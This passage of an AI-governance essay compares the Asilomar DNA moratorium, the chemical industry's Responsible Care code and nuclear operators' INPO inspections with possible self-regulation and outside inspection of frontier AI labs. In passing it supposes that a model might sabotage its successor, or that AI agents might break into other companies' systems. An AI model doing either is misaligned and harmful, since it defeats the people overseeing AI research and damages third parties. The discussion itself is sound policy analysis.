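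A precaution can be useful even if people take it to avoid a law. Fear of legislation probably made the scientists stricter than they would otherwise have been, but it also gave them a reason to appear more united and more in control than they were. Outsiders were not entirely convinced, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned some of the research at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the ban to six months.

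### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI draw different lessons from these events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses it to argue that risky research can continue under controls without losing its benefits, and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that oversight and innovation can coexist. The second lesson has more support, because the scientists postponed a few experiments for months and did not have to give up a field. But decades without an accident are weak evidence of how well the controls worked, since the danger was small to begin with.

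AI labs are most similar to the biologists in number, although only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas by 1975 any competent laboratory could buy what it needed to splice genes. A small group can negotiate more easily, but these companies are direct rivals, and some are in countries that may not join an agreement. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes this as a collective action problem, which was also Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment. Thorsteinson, writing on a forum for effective altruists, doubts that a voluntary moratorium on AI would work at all.

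The commercial stakes are far higher for AI than they were for recombinant DNA, which had no practical use in 1974. Only a few company scientists went to Asilomar. Berg came to believe that Genentech's sale of shares did more than any argument to end talk in Congress of banning the research. He advised scientists to agree on rules with the public early, because once company researchers dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Company researchers already dominate work on the most capable AI.

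Yet biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines more strictly than most universities did, even though the guidelines didn't bind them. Berg thought the companies feared that neighbours would picket their plants and shut them down. They could also afford better facilities, and complying didn't stop them from selling anything. A long pause in automated research would cost an AI lab much more than installing an airlock cost a drug company.

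Biologists' work was also easier for others to observe. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach. An AI company can profit from a better model without revealing how much of the research its agents did, and outsiders could not verify even the delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

No funder has as much power over AI labs as NIH had over biologists. The labs get their money from investors and customers, most of whom would like better models sooner. A government could attach safety conditions to its own contracts, but a lab with enough private revenue could decline them, much as Boyer's experiment fell outside the grant system because Genentech paid for it.

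The labs could copy the precision of the 1974 letter. They could all agree, for example, that no new model will work on its successor until an outside evaluator has tested it. They would find it harder to copy how the pause ended, because biologists could count how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model would sabotage its successor.

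In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) suggests that the genetic-engineering model might suit AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. For AI that needs great resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, he suggests nuclear technology as the model instead. Automated research at the leading labs fits the second description better because it depends on very large numbers of chips.

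## Voluntary codes in the chemical and nuclear industries

Vermeer's model for resource-intensive AI draws on nuclear power, which also offers an example of self-regulation. Since the early 1980s, American nuclear operators have helped to inspect and grade one another's plants, which has probably made the plants safer. Chemical companies adopted a voluntary code in 1989, with much worse results. These two cases are a better guide than single-company codes to what AI labs might achieve together, because each had to influence many companies at once.

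### A code after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In American polls, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a code that had begun in Canada four years earlier, and required all its members to take part.

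The code contained more than 100 management practices, but it didn't specify what they should achieve. For example, it called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time of the study.

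### Did members cut their pollution faster?

King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The code's membership grew from 130 companies to 160, and members owned about a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, the researchers weighted 246 of them by toxicity:

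plant's emissions = Σ (toxicity weight × pounds released)

The weights came from the smallest spill of each chemical that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. They took emissions above the prediction as a sign of poor management.

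Members began with worse records than similar companies, and in the main model they improved more slowly. In a second model, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. But that estimate relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990, so the model might have missed a real effect.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the industry could advertise great progress. The code may have contributed little to this, since after 1990 companies outside the programme began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

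The comparison could still be unfair to members if they reported their emissions more carefully or had harder problems to solve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for such differences, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure forcing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, although the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect that plant's pollution.

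By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out between three and four years of reductions at a typical plant. The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found a rise of 7–9% in toxic air pollution per employee, and only in some of its models. But neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

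The code seems to have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three per 100 plants each year. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Companies have strong reasons to prevent explosions, which can kill employees and destroy a plant. Neighbours, however, bear much of the harm from routine pollution. Sharing advice may be enough to help companies do what already benefits them, but it gives them little reason to pay for what mainly benefits others.

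### Outside certification

Defenders of Responsible Care could object that these studies describe the old programme. The programme's vice-president responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes.

The earlier checks had been weak. From 1996, people from other chemical companies reviewed each member's procedures, but *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) notes that these reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations. In 1998 a campaign group asked facilities for information that the code required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. The association approved outside certification in 2002 and made it mandatory from 2005, with renewal every three years.

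Certification had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification led to no statistically discernible change in emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. There may have been less room to improve safety by then. Their 2014 draft found that members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies, perhaps because the others had caught up.

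For emissions, a likely explanation is that the certifiers checked management practices. A company could have a good plan, a responsible manager and complete records without reducing its pollution. An outside auditor adds little if the standard doesn't require the result the public cares about.

### Why members can benefit without improving

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) uses Responsible Care to illustrate the free-rider problem. A company that installs cleaner equipment pays the full cost, but every chemical company benefits from the industry's better reputation, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

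A shared code can make this worse, because companies that follow it closely look much like those that ignore it. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record can join to protect itself from campaigners and lawsuits. As a member, it faces less outside pressure and may put less effort into reducing pollution. The industry association can't easily respond with fines, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

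The evidence that members made too little effort is stronger than the evidence that polluters joined to look responsible. Members did have worse records in 1990, but many of the worst polluters may already have been in the trade association, which existed before the code and imposed it on every member. King and Lenox found no sign that heavy polluters rushed to join later.

Some companies can still be expected to make an effort, because they have a lot to lose if the code fails. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, whose reputation depends heavily on the industry's. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for differences between companies in their draft, they found that only a small group of plants had reduced pollution per employee because of the code, while a much larger group had increased it.

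### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

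INPO inspected every site once every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched staff at work and tested operators in a simulator. INPO paid its own staff as well as the industry did, so it could hire people who understood the plants.

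INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public but revealed them to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. About 40% of sites earned a 1, which one former executive compared to an Academy Award, and INPO congratulated them at a dinner afterwards.

The grades also affect insurance premiums. Operators insure one another against damage to their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with top grades. The company requires operators to belong to INPO or to show that they have equally good oversight. A chief executive therefore has a financial interest in the safety of other companies' plants, as well as in the industry's reputation.

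INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it tells the NRC.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

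INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they gave it the lowest grade, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that its standards were "unacceptably low". In October 1986 INPO raised the grade to a 4.

Five months later the NRC learned that operators had been asleep in the control room. Within days, it ordered the plant to shut down, according to NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). Staff later described rubber-band fights and video games, and one person reported a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

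*Changing Business as Usual* attributes the shutdown to INPO's concerns, but Pate's letter gives a different account. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers reported the behaviour to managers without success and then told the NRC. INPO had identified weak management more than two years earlier, but the plant kept running for over a year after receiving the lowest grade.

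INPO had more influence on what happened next. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators, replaced managers at the plant and submitted a recovery plan. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the underlying problems were at headquarters and that the plant's improvements were unlikely to last. In September 1987 the plant again received the lowest grade. When INPO presented its findings the next month, Everett asked in effect why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

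In his January 1988 letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held responsible. He asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin wrote in his covering note that the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

Austin resigned on February 3, after the letter became public, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company named a new president and a new head of its nuclear business and announced that Everett would retire.

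INPO was only partly responsible for this. NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) attributes the management changes to the shutdown order, and the company's eventual response to "prodding" by the NRC and other organisations. The shutdown lasted two years and cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO's criticism made it hard for the directors to keep blaming the operators, but the company was also losing money every day the plant stayed closed.

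### Did INPO make reactors safer?

By 2010 American reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and ran more efficiently. Collective radiation accident rates had fallen by a factor of six. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped. It also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists thought INPO had not inspected some plants rigorously enough and questioned its impartiality because the industry funds it.

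Researchers cannot measure INPO's contribution as they measured Responsible Care's, because no comparable group of American nuclear operators exists outside it. The presidential commission had also recommended strict government standards, so regulation may account for some of the improvement. Owners also had commercial reasons to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly produces no electricity to sell. The case for INPO therefore rests on its detailed inspections and on episodes like Peach Bottom, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

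### What the AI industry has

Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective codes usually combine outside pressure with impartial checks. Responsible Care gained outside checks in 2005 but still had no equivalent of the NRC. The table compares both programmes with the leading AI labs.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Leading AI labs, late 2026 |
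|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory for members of the trade association, which companies may choose not to join | In practice, every company that runs a reactor belongs | Companies may choose whether to join the Frontier Model Forum |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then outside certification of management practices | A large team visits every site every two years | Some outside reviews, on terms that each lab agrees |
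| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the programme's first decade | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums and reports to the regulator | Bad publicity, and fines under some laws |
| Shared liability | A shared reputation | A shared reputation and a mutual insurer | A shared reputation |
| State backing | No regulator enforces the code | The NRC can close a plant | Some laws enforce companies' own frameworks, and the US government has restricted particular models |

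The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the labs have to a joint safety body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research and develops good practices. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help a lab fix a weakness that a rival has already found, much as chemical companies exchanged advice on preventing accidents. But the founders didn't set it up to inspect or grade its members, and a company can train a frontier model without joining.

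Outside inspection of AI labs has begun, but on a small scale. METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 took roughly 28 person-weeks. An INPO team spends about 40 person-weeks on the visit alone, and INPO inspects the whole industry. The AI Safety Index grades labs mostly on public documents, whereas INPO's inspectors examine the plants themselves. AI executives could copy INPO by letting one team examine every lab and present the results privately to all the executives.

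Peer pressure might be weaker among AI labs than among nuclear operators because the labs compete more directly. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so an executive could lend staff to a struggling company without losing customers to it. An AI lab that explains how it monitors its research agents may also reveal how to run them. The Deepwater Horizon commission raised similar concerns about trade secrets in the oil industry. However, nuclear operators were also fragmented before Three Mile Island, and the accident persuaded them to cooperate.

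A mutual insurer could give labs a financial interest in one another's safety, but AI companies have little history of large losses on which to base premiums. They also have no operating licence that a regulator could revoke. SB 53's maximum fine is slightly smaller than the $1.25 million fine over Peach Bottom. That fine was the largest in the NRC's history at the time, but it was trivial compared with the cost of the shutdown.

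An AI version of INPO would probably be most useful against dangers that labs already want to prevent, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems or thieves stealing model weights. Slowing automated research is more like reducing pollution, because the lab would bear the burden while much of the benefit went to others. Inspectors would have to check what the lab did, such as how many days it waited before using a new model to work on its successor, because certifying that it had a policy would do little. They would also need to report breaches to a regulator that could stop the next training run.
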